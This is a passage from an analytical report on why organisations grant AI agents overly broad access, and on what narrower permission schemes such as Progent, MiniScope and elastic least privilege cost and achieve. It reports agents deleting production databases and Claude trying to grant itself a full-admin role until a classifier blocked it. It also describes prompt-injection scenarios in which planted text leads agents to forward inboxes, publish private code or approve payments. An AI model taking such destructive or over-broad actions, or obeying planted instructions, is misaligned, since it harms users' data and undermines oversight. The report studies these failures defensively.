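However, the fact that others share the losses can't explain several of the best-documented failures, because the people whose agents caused them bore a large share of the loss themselves. Jer Crane created the token himself and, as the founder of PocketOS, had a great deal to lose, although his customers suffered too. Alexey Grigorev lost years of his own course data, and the developer whose 22 tables Prisma dropped was working on a personal project.

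The rule can account for these cases if people underestimate the risk. Someone who would bear the entire $500,000 loss will still grant broad access if they think narrowing it reduces the chance of a loss by less than 0.144 percentage points. Most people who give an agent production access have never seen it delete anything, so they may put the risk that low. Charging them for the loss beforehand would not correct this factual mistake.

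### Platforms that promise a quick start

A company that sells developer tools has a similar reason to favour broad access. A new user who gets an "access denied" error in the first ten minutes may try a competitor's product. If an agent deletes something a year later, its user is already a customer and usually bears most of the loss. AWS's starter toolkit created a role automatically, which AWS advertised as "Instant Setup", and Railway acknowledged that its easiest path gave users a token with more access than the job required.

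Vendors advertise agents that interrupt users less. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that its coding agent would stop asking users to approve each action and would instead have an automated classifier block risky ones. Anthropic reports that business users of this mode complete about 25% more pull requests. The difference may arise because heavier users were more likely to adopt the mode, but Anthropic's decision to publish the figure shows that it expects customers to value higher output.

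None of this proves that a vendor chose a broad default to win customers. AWS said instead that a broad role makes it easier to build prototypes, and a developer taking a shortcut under a deadline could have chosen the same default. Internal records of the decision would help settle the question, as would figures on how many new users give up after a permission error, which vendors probably have but haven't published.

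Competition can also push vendors to narrow access once the harm becomes public. Replit began separating its customers' databases within days of deleting Jason Lemkin's data, and Railway changed its API within days of Crane's post. Anthropic's new mode ignores users' broadest standing approvals, such as those that let any Python program run. A default is therefore most likely to stay broad when it has caused no well-known failure, or when customers blame themselves for the failures it causes.

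### Targets for using AI

Some managers reward employees for using AI, which could encourage them to connect agents quickly and leave permissions for later. At the time of the Cost Explorer outage, for example, Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking whether they did, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*.

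Amazon later went further and ranked employees' AI use on internal leaderboards. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026), an article from the Financial Times, reports that Amazon took the leaderboards offline after the newspaper wrote that some workers were automating unnecessary tasks to climb the rankings. Microsoft made AI use mandatory for developers and a core measure in their appraisals, and Shopify built it into performance reviews. The law firm Shoosmiths offered its staff a £1 million bonus for logging a million prompts in a year, and they did it four months early. One systems engineer, whose employer the article doesn't name, described the attitude as "move quickly, adopt it fast, we'll see where we are later".

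Targets like these change what people do, though not always in the way managers want. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Many employees stopped almost exactly at the threshold, and 31% of queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work. When the company lowered the target to 100, queries fell by 30%, but useful queries hardly changed because repeated or off-task ones made up about nine-tenths of the drop.

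The study doesn't show that targets lead to broader permissions, because employees at that company were sending queries to an assistant. The examples in the Irish Times don't show it either. An engineer with a deadline to show some AI use might plausibly lend an agent their own credentials instead of requesting a new role, but nobody seems to have measured this. There is also no evidence that Amazon's target influenced the role involved in the Cost Explorer outage, which Amazon attributes to a misconfiguration.

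Surveys offer more direct but weaker evidence that speed affects access. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 39% of organisations said pressure to release software quickly got in the way of fixing security problems before deployment. That figure covers all security problems, not only excessive access. Axios' *AI security gaps and recommendations revealed in new report from Delinea* says security teams often face pressure to relax access controls, make exceptions or rely on standing privileges. It also reports that fewer than one in three organisations consistently enforce security requirements that conflict with business speed. But it is sponsored content for Delinea, which sells access controls, and it gives no figure for how often teams face this pressure.

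By contrast, a survey by Apono, another access-control vendor, suggests that organisations don't always give in to pressure for speed. *Agentic AI Risk Survey* (Avner, 2026) reports that 98% of 250 senior security leaders said concerns about security and data had slowed their organisation's agent projects, added scrutiny or reduced the projects' scope. But one extra review meeting would be enough to count as "added scrutiny", and the respondents were describing the effect of their own work.

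Both pressures may exist in the same company, and a slow approval process might even encourage teams to go around it. In a Palo Alto Networks survey, 43% of organisations had discovered agents or automated workflows running without security approval or oversight in the past year, but the survey doesn't show whether slow approval was the reason.

### No owner, number or deadline

Even if everyone agrees that an agent has too much access, it may be nobody's job to reduce it. The Aembit survey found responsibility spread across several teams, and sometimes no clear owner. Projects also end without anybody removing the access they used. Cequence reports that organisations have paused, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots. It says many of these had working credentials that nobody cleaned up, but doesn't give a number.

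Organisations handle flaws in software products more systematically than excess access. The CVE programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number, which lets a security team look up the affected versions, find them with a scanner, install the supplier's fix and confirm that the flaw has gone. Many companies also set deadlines based on how serious a flaw is. An agent's excess access usually has no CVE number, and there is no corrected version to install, because every product involved may be working as documented.

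In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) describe a case from their own reviews of coding agents. Three developers on one team had turned off their agents' approval requests because the interruptions slowed their work. Their development environments also held credentials for production databases. While debugging, two of the agents ran commands that deleted production tables.

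Both tables were temporary, and the developers had just created them and meant to rebuild them, so no production data was lost. A review found that the deletions were authorised and harmless, and the organisation didn't treat them as security incidents. But nothing in the set-up distinguished a temporary table from one full of customer records. An organisation that reviewed only events could close both cases without changing the agents' access.

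Salomon and colleagues propose a lasting record for this kind of exposure, which they call an "agentic posture vulnerability". They would open one when four conditions hold:

- The exposure lasts beyond a single event.
- It applies to work the organisation expects the agent to do.
- The agent can cause something with serious consequences.
- That effect goes beyond what the task authorises, lacks a required check or would be too hard to trace afterwards.

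In the three developers' case, the record would list who is responsible for the platform, the credentials and the database, and the date for reviewing any risk they accept. It would stay open until a test showed that the agents could no longer change the structure of a production database without separate authorisation. Under an ordinary alert system, the security team would have had nothing more to do once it found that the two deletions were harmless.

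This account is limited evidence. Salomon and colleagues work for Bluebear Security, which develops security products for coding agents. They can't release the underlying records, and they say that one case doesn't show how common the problem is. They also haven't tested whether their proposed record would lead to faster repairs, though they suggest a way to test this.

AWS fixed the storage flaw in its starter toolkit and gave it a CVE number, but only issued a warning about the toolkit's broad default role. This one case is consistent with companies acting faster on problems that fit an established process. But the storage flaw was also easier to fix without breaking anyone's agents, which may have mattered more than the CVE number.

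Giving a weakness a number and a severity rating doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, an average of 19% of application security issues rated high or critical reached production within 90 days. For 30% of organisations, a major barrier to fixing problems before deployment was the lack of agreed rules for when to accept a known weakness. Excess access would be harder to manage by numbering and rating, because a scanner can detect which version of a program is installed but not which permissions an agent's next task will need.

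### The 93% approval rate

Some organisations accept broad credentials for an agent because a person has to approve its actions. This safeguard works only if the person pays attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

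Careful users could also approve 93% of requests, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous and another 60 are harmless but unhelpful. A careful user who rejects all 70 has an approval rate of 93%. A user who rejects 70 requests at random has the same approval rate but lets through about nine of the ten dangerous ones. Telling these users apart requires knowing how often they approve dangerous requests.

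In a later experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more other prompts.

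The drop is good evidence of fatigue, though the testers may have caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands overall than they would in real work. They were using an environment set up for the study and had no code or customers of their own to protect. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and even the testers who had seen few prompts missed most of them.

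Users pay more attention to some decisions than to others. By August, users were approving 97% of individual prompts, according to Anthropic, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. A rejected plan may only mean that the user wants something changed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that people are willing to refuse a request when it gives them a meaningful decision to make.

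Users who tire of approving actions one at a time can also end up granting standing permission. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. In Okta's *AI agents are the new insider threat* (2026), Mrityunjay Gautam, the security chief of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, describes users who say yes without reading and eventually tell the agent to stop asking.

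Fatigue helps explain why approval checks stop working, but it doesn't explain as well why an organisation would give an agent administrator access on its first day. It does make narrow access harder to sustain. Parkinson and colleagues point out that if an agent starts with few permissions and has to ask for more, users are likely to approve broad increases just to get on with their work. Many organisations don't rely on human approval at all. In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers that Zorz reported, 70% let agents act without it.

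### When broad access is a reasonable choice

Broad access can also be the right choice for everyone, rather than a mistake or a choice that suits the team but not the organisation. Nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent will need, and a team that tries may have to revise the list every few weeks. Anthropic's engineers describe a similar problem with sandboxes, which they call safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

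The result of the earlier example changes if the work has to be repeated. If the agent's tasks change every month and the team spends $720 each time to narrow its access, the cost is $8,640 a year. If this prevents an expected loss of only $5,000 a year, the organisation as a whole is better off granting broad access. The same is true if the team narrows the access only once but the worst possible loss is less than $72,000, since 1% of that is $720.

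The defence of broad access is strongest when the agent's actions are reversible, the stakes are low, and the data is isolated. An agent that edits a draft website under version control, with no access to the live site or customer records, meets all three conditions. If it ruins the draft, someone can restore an earlier version.

Each condition is easy to misjudge. An agent with read-only access can't change anything, but if it publishes a confidential file, the disclosure is irreversible. A deletion is reversible only if there is a backup the agent can't delete, and Crane believed he had no such backup. The stakes depend on the worst thing the agent could do, not on what it has done so far. The three developers in Salomon and colleagues' account could have cited a record without harm, since the only production tables their agents deleted were disposable. Their data wasn't isolated, because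 the development environments held production credentials.

Uncertainty about what an agent needs is also a weak excuse for granting it everything. A team may not know which files an agent will have to read next month, but it usually knows that the agent will never need to delete the production database. Suppose, again with invented figures, that blocking a few such actions takes an hour of work, costing $120, and removes four-fifths of an expected loss of $5,000. The organisation avoids an expected loss of $4,000. The team's own share of that is $400, so blocking the actions is worthwhile even if the team considers only its own interests. If it doesn't block them, either the platform offers no way to do so or the team hasn't thought of it.

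### Incentives, ignorance or missing tools

A team with poor incentives knows how to narrow an agent's access but doesn't find it worth the trouble. An uninformed team is willing to narrow the access but doesn't know that it is too broad, or doesn't know which permissions to remove. A team without the right tools knows which permissions to remove but has no practical way to remove them.

| Cause | What should narrow access | Evidence so far |
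|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Having the team bear more of the loss, or giving it time for the work | No direct test |
| Ignorance | Clearer error messages and descriptions of permissions | Two small experiments with server software |
| Missing tools | A narrower token or role that is as easy to choose as the broad one | Individual cases, such as PocketOS |

A single failure often has more than one cause. Crane says he didn't know what his token could do, and Railway probably offered no convenient alternative anyway. The developers who turned off their agents' approval requests are a clearer case of incentives, because they knew about the check and removed it to work faster. So are the programmers Madden describes, who knowingly give agents production credentials for convenience.

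Steffen's remark about awareness is therefore less conclusive than it seems, because security leaders can know the principle of least privilege without knowing which permissions a particular agent needs. The mismatch between confidence and practice in his own survey suggests that this practical ignorance is common. Research on cloud services also points to practical difficulties. The Internet Society names usability failures and inadequate support among the main causes of configuration errors. *Mapping the Cloud* (2026), which analysed about 251,900 posts about security and privacy on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, identified insufficient documentation as one of the problems. However, people who don't care about security are unlikely to post questions about it, so forum posts will tend to show ignorance and missing tools more than poor incentives.

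An incident inside Anthropic suggests that AI agents can grant too much access even without the usual human incentives. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but a classifier blocked it. Claude had no budget to protect and wouldn't have borne any of the loss, though its training may have rewarded finishing tasks quickly. It may also have learned from the many online examples in which people solve access problems by granting broad roles.

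The experiments by Shen and colleagues are the best evidence that people grant too much access out of ignorance, but they couldn't test the effect of incentives. The participants had no product to release and no manager waiting, so they had little reason to prefer the quick fix once they could see a better one. An engineer with the same information and a deadline in an hour might still choose the administrator role.

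Companies' existing records could help separate the causes of excessive access. If deadlines matter, teams should grant broader roles in the days before a release than in quiet weeks, and seldom trim them afterwards. If ignorance matters more, roles should be about equally broad at both times but narrow after the company improves its error messages. If customers switched quickly when a platform introduced a narrower token, that would suggest they had lacked only the tool. If most kept creating the broad token, researchers would still have to find out whether they knew about the narrower one.

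A large company could test this more directly by randomly assigning its teams to four groups. One group would get a monthly report of each agent's unused permissions, another would have the cost of any agent incident charged to its budget, a third would get both, and the last neither. All four would need the same tools for narrowing access. After six months, the company could compare how many permissions each group's agents held beyond what their tasks required. It would have to assess what the tasks required separately rather than infer it from usage logs.

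## What narrower access costs and how well it works

Organisations can narrow their agents' access in several ways, but each takes staff time, causes interruptions or delays, or prevents the agent from finishing some legitimate tasks. Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should judge these methods by how often they refuse legitimate requests and how much they burden users and slow the agent, as well as by the attacks they stop. The field has no agreed criteria for this. Microsoft and AWS recommend several of the methods but give no results for any of them, so the best measurements come from research prototypes and simulated tasks.

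### A separate identity and a named owner

Giving each agent its own identity lets a security team shut out one misbehaving agent without cutting off the others. Microsoft advises organisations to write down what each agent may do and why, and to name a person who approves its access and responds to incidents. It also suggests rehearsing a shutdown, which helps only if it cancels the agent's credentials.

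Narrower access mostly adds administrative work. Somebody has to register each agent, replace its credentials, review its permissions and retire it when the project ends. In AWS's guidance on agents, *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends a review every quarter. If each review takes half an hour, a company with 100 agents would spend 200 hours a year on reviews.

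A separate identity can still carry broad permissions, as the roles from AgentCore's starter toolkit did. Microsoft therefore also suggests building roles around small tasks, such as "Create a draft ticket", with different roles for reading and writing. Nobody seems to have measured how many incidents this prevents, and the comparison in VentureBeat's survey was inconclusive.

### Permissions that last for one task

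Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a read-only role, the agent's job grows to include fixing the problems it finds, and the team grants broader access than it intended. With temporary elevation, the agent keeps its small role, receives more permissions when a task requires them and loses them afterwards. AWS recommends credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes. The Drift thieves could use their tokens for at least ten days. A stolen credential that followed AWS's recommendation would stop working within an hour, though a thief who could get another would still have access.

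An hour of access is still long enough for most of the damage in the cases so far. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the export of Cloudflare's support cases took just over three minutes. Temporary access protects systems while an agent is idle. It does much less during the task, when the agent has the extra permissions and may also be reading text that misleads it.

A person or a program has to decide on each request for access. If a program approves requests automatically, an agent following planted instructions may get what it asks for, and if a person reviews them, approval fatigue sets in. An agent on a long task also has to renew its credentials, or the task fails halfway. Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub can already issue tokens that cover only named repositories and expire after one hour. Limiting access to less than an hour requires either a way to revoke tokens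 early or a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and GitHub.

A system may also authorise each call correctly but fail to withdraw the authority after use, a distinction made in *CreepScope* (2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives a hypothetical example in which the system checks a customer-support agent's permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's components can then use account functions that should require a fresh check every time.

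### A ceiling that no grant can exceed

An AWS permission boundary sets the most access an agent can have, whatever anyone later grants it. If an agent's role allows deletion but its boundary doesn't, AWS refuses the call. Without a boundary, an agent that can edit permission policies could give itself more access. AWS also warns against responding to access errors by adding permissions without asking whether the agent should have tried the action. A boundary limits the harm this can do even if nobody notices the mistake.

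One permission ceiling can cover many agents, so it takes less work to maintain than a separate design for each. But when a legitimate task needs access above the ceiling, someone with the authority to change it has to do so, perhaps in the middle of an emergency. Teams can avoid this by setting the ceiling high, but then each agent keeps a lot of access it doesn't need. Ceilings work best for blocking the few actions that no agent should ever take, such as deleting the production database, because a team can list these without knowing much about future tasks.

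Bouras and colleagues limit an agent's permissions separately for each coding task. Their system predicts what the task needs before any repository text or tool output is available, so planted text can't influence the limit. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the second agent's permissions must fall within the same limit. In their tests, the full design, which includes these limits, sharply reduced successful planted actions, with only slightly fewer repairs completed. A prediction made that early could still leave out a permission that the agent turns out to need once it has read the code.

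### Policies written from logs

A team that doesn't know what an agent needs can let it work for a while and see what it uses. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer reads the log of an agent's calls and generates a policy from the permissions it finds. This gives the team evidence for trimming an old role that people are afraid to change. The method takes little staff time, but the agent has to run with broad access while the log records its calls.

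Logs miss legitimate needs that rarely arise. Suppose an agent has to restore a database once a year on average, at no particular time. There is a 78% chance that 90 days of logs contain no restoration (e^(−90/365)), and a 37% chance that a full year of logs contains none. A policy generated from those logs would then block the restoration when the company needed it. A team can keep such permissions in a separate role that a person activates in an emergency, but it has to identify them without relying on the logs.

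Logs also don't show whether the agent needed each permission it used. AWS doesn't publish figures on how much access its generated policies remove or how often they block legitimate work.

### Rules enforced outside the model

A credential's permissions are often too coarse to express what the user wants. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) notes that an OAuth scope covers a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, not the particular transfer the user asked for. A program placed between the agent and its tools can apply finer rules to each call, but most agents don't come with one. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common frameworks for building agents, which let developers choose an agent's tools but by default don't check whether each call is authorised. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed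 142 studies on the security of AI-assisted programming and found that most defences rely on a model's judgment.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every call against a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email, and the first rules allow only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent mail and post the summary on Slack, so the model adds rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks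 the attempt, and the agent still posts the summary.

The planted instruction might also mislead the model that writes the rules, so Progent uses a solver, a program that analyzes logical conditions, to check whether a revision would permit anything new. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect automatically, and the rest need approval. In the tests, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

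Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, messaging, travel and office work, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, but show this only in charts, without stating the rates. With some other models, the agents completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

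These results assume a careless user who approves every request for more permissions. The low attack rates are more impressive because nobody screened the requests, but Progent's main guarantee therefore provided no protection. The rates depended on the rule-writing model, which seldom proposed a harmful permission. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the rules, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never, for example, allow money transfers to arbitrary recipients. Real people were much less careful in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts.

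Most of the tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted more attacks on its own, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, so Progent will probably help less as models improve. Progent can also only block tool calls that pass through it. The easiest version to install is a proxy, which can't check calls to tools built into the agent. If the PocketOS agent sent its deletion request from a built-in shell, the request would have bypassed the proxy. Developers can cover built-in tools by adding Progent to the agent's code.

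*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permission scopes that services already offer and selects the smallest set each request needs. The agent submits a plan, MiniScope determines which scopes the planned calls need, and the user approves any new ones for a single use, for the session or permanently. MiniScope holds the user's real credentials, so the agent can't use them without passing its checks.

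Choosing the narrowest scope for each call can grant more access than necessary, because one broader scope may cover several calls. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations work with more than one scope. Suppose one call needs either scope A, which allows 5 operations, or scope C, which allows 8. A second call needs either scope B, which allows 6, or scope C. Choosing A and B allows up to 11 operations, while C covers both calls and allows only 8. MiniScope solves this as an optimisation problem in which each scope is weighted by the number of operations it allows.

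That measure treats permission to delete a calendar the same as permission to read one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes a related difficulty, that a task can have several minimal sets of permissions, none broader than another. More than one set then satisfies least privilege, and someone has to judge which of the possible harms matters most.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with the permission lists of ten real services and with requests written by a language model. MiniScope added 1–6% to the time an agent took. When language models chose the scopes instead, commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the kind of user. For 500 requests, that would be 90 to 300 confirmations, probably enough to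 make people stop reading them.

The evaluation doesn't measure how often attacks succeed or how many tasks the agent completes. MiniScope blocks any call outside the permissions the user has approved, so its protection depends on what those permissions are. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent is answering an email that contains an instruction to delete that email afterwards. MiniScope asks for permission to send and delete messages, and the user refuses. This prevents the deletion, but also the reply the user wanted. If the user had already allowed the agent to send mail, a planted instruction could have made it send something else.

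Some access can be removed without breaking any of an agent's tools. Zhu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's Gmail connection, which was advertised as read-only, requested permissions covering 50 operations when permissions covering 32 would have been enough for its tools. They found six such cases among the connections that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025.

*Beyond OAuth* reports the best results. Its system uses the user's request to work out which operations to permit. In tests, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack. But the researchers assembled the benchmark themselves, and real requests are often too vague for a system to tell exactly which operations to permit.

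### Limiting the damage instead

Delayed deletion (such as Railway's 48-hour delay), separate backups and peer review reduce the harm an agent can do without changing its permissions. They suit an agent whose needs are hard to predict, because nobody has to work out in advance which permissions it needs. The company pays for extra storage and reviewers' time, and data that should be deleted, for instance at a customer's request, takes longer to disappear. The agent's access still has to be restricted enough that it can't delete the backups.

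Backups and delays can't undo a disclosure. In the GitHub demonstration, deleting the pull request that revealed the user's salary would not have removed copies people had already made. A company can make a leaked credential harmless by replacing it, as Cloudflare did, but it can't replace a customer's medical history. Parkinson and colleagues observe that a disclosure can happen in seconds. They conclude that an organisation should forbid any permission whose misuse can't be undone, or require approval each time it is used.

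Peer review can prevent a disclosure if the reviewer sees the action that would cause it in time to stop it. But Jha and colleagues describe a level of autonomy at which people no longer approve an agent's individual steps, only the finished result, such as a pull request. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with the proposed code even if the agent sent confidential files elsewhere while writing it.

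### Elastic least privilege, an untested proposal

In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, a design that combines several of these methods. Nobody has tested it. Their worked example comes from a short simulation with settings they chose to make the design's behaviour visible, and they warn against reading it as an empirical result.

The example is a coding agent whose user maintains a public repository, A, contributes to another public one, D, and owns 48 private ones. The agent's baseline permission, which it always has, is to read the issues on A and D. It can temporarily get permission to read and write code in all 50 repositories and to open pull requests. A ceiling forbids deletion and administrative changes. It also forbids combining all three properties in Meta's rule, which here are reading untrusted text, having access to private data and writing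 to a public repository.

Temporary permissions use up units from the agent's budget, which holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. Permission to read has a weight of 1 and permission to write has a weight of 3. The program that issues credentials calculates the units to deduct by adding up the weights and multiplying the total by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the forbidden combination of three properties already present in the session. The multiplier is 1.5 with one property present and 3 with two. The program always refuses to grant the third. Repeated requests use extra units, and the extra amount shrinks over time.

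At minute 40, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in A. The charge for reading A's code is 1.5 units a minute, because the session already includes untrusted issues. The charge for reading and writing would be (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because writing to A adds a second property. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault. It then holds read and write access for another six minutes, at 14 units a minute with the surcharge, and gives up both permissions. The total charge is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. It would have been 240 if the agent had requested both permissions for 20 minutes at the outset.

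Later the agent summarises the issues in D and reads a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. It requests access to one private repository a minute, and by the eighth, the rate at which it uses its budget has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. When it tries to open a pull request on D, the issuer refuses because of the ceiling. The remaining budget doesn't cover a ninth repository, so the owner receives a single request, which grows to cover 22 private repositories even though the task was to summarise issues. About 20 minutes into the task, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories. A second attempt to publish also fails because the issuer has a record that the session has had private data.

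The ceiling prevented the leak in this simulation. The budget still let the agent read eight private repositories, and the agent could have sent the code out through any channel the issuer didn't control. The design works only if every credential goes through the issuer and every permission has the right label. For example, using a token left in a file, like the one at PocketOS, would not count against the agent's budget.

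In such a system, a planted instruction could use up the budget and hold up legitimate work, and companies would have little to guide them in choosing the weights and the budget. It is also unclear whether seeing the prices would be enough to make an agent economise. In ToolPrivBench, privilege labels delayed the use of powerful tools more than they prevented it. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing agents that only see prices with agents that also have an enforced budget.

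### What vendors and governments advise

Vendors' advice can be much stricter than their products' defaults. AWS's guidance lists granting broad permissions "for convenience" as a mistake and rates the risk as high, but its AgentCore starter toolkit and its role manager can both create broad roles automatically. Microsoft tells customers to limit permissions by resource, data and operation, but in its mail service, an application's permission to read mail covers every mailbox unless an administrator limits it.

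Such defaults leave customers to narrow access themselves. AWS lists eight steps for doing this, and Microsoft suggests spending the next 30 to 90 days listing agents, removing broad roles and setting up logs. Both companies sell tools for this.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hasn't finished any guidance on agents' identity and access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project on applying existing identity standards to agents. The proposal received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), still invites comments and leaves open what the project will produce. In a post drawing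 on the responses, NIST wrote that identity systems have had many of these problems for decades.

National cyber agencies recommend stricter limits than the vendors do. In the guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate, six agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to finance, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks its permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted agent. In an August notice about an incident with an AI agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice and recommended that a person review and approve an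 agent's actions.

This is the safest advice, but an organisation that follows it literally probably also loses the most, because it can't use agents for any work with sensitive data or live systems. Kiro, for example, would not have been allowed to repair a live AWS service. The agencies have no products to sell, but they also don't lose anything when agents leave work undone.

### One coding agent, three tasks

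The drawbacks of narrower access are easier to compare using a single example. The coding agent in Parkinson and colleagues' GitHub example has about 40 tools and access to 50 repositories. Its first task, which needs two tools, is to summarise the issues in a public repository, A. It then fixes a failing build in A, then a similar fault in a private repository, B.

Suppose each repair needs five other tools: two to read the code and the build log, and three to create a branch, edit a file and open a pull request. Suppose also that the agent makes 10 calls in the first task and 30 in each repair, and that its owner can set permissions tool by tool. Each permission covers one tool on one repository.

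| Approach | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Human decisions after set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad token | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Broad token, with approval of every call | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 70 |
| Broad token under a ceiling that bars four tools | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Policy from logs of earlier tasks | 2,000 | 2, then 7 | 7, then 12 | 2 |
| One narrow token for all three tasks | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
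| New token for each task | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Baseline plus temporary permissions | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Rules on every call, as in Progent | About 2 | About 5 | About 5 | About 4 |
| Elastic least privilege | 2 | Up to 7 | Up to 7 | 0 |

Giving the agent its own identity wouldn't change any of these numbers. MiniScope isn't in the table because it can't restrict access below the narrowest scope a service offers, so its result would depend on the scopes GitHub offers. The figure for Progent applies the 6% rate from AgentDojo to 70 revisions, one for each call, and the rate may well differ for coding tasks.

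The policy built from logs blocks each repair until somebody adds the missing permissions, because the agent has never done that work before. The ceiling removes only a tenth of the permissions, but that tenth matters more than most of the rest if the four barred tools are the ones that delete things or change settings. Elastic least privilege needs no decisions during the work only because the owner has already chosen a baseline, a budget and a ceiling. It could also let the agent obtain access to other repositories without asking.

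Checking only the finished pull requests would cut the 70 approvals to two, but the user would not learn what else the agent had read.

The single narrow token grants 14 permissions instead of 2,000 and requires no further decisions, but it lets the agent read A's public issues, read B's private code and open a pull request on A in the same session. An instruction planted in one of A's issues could therefore get B's code published during the first task. If the user made a new token for each task, GitHub would block the agent from reading B's code or publishing it, but the user would have to make two more decisions.
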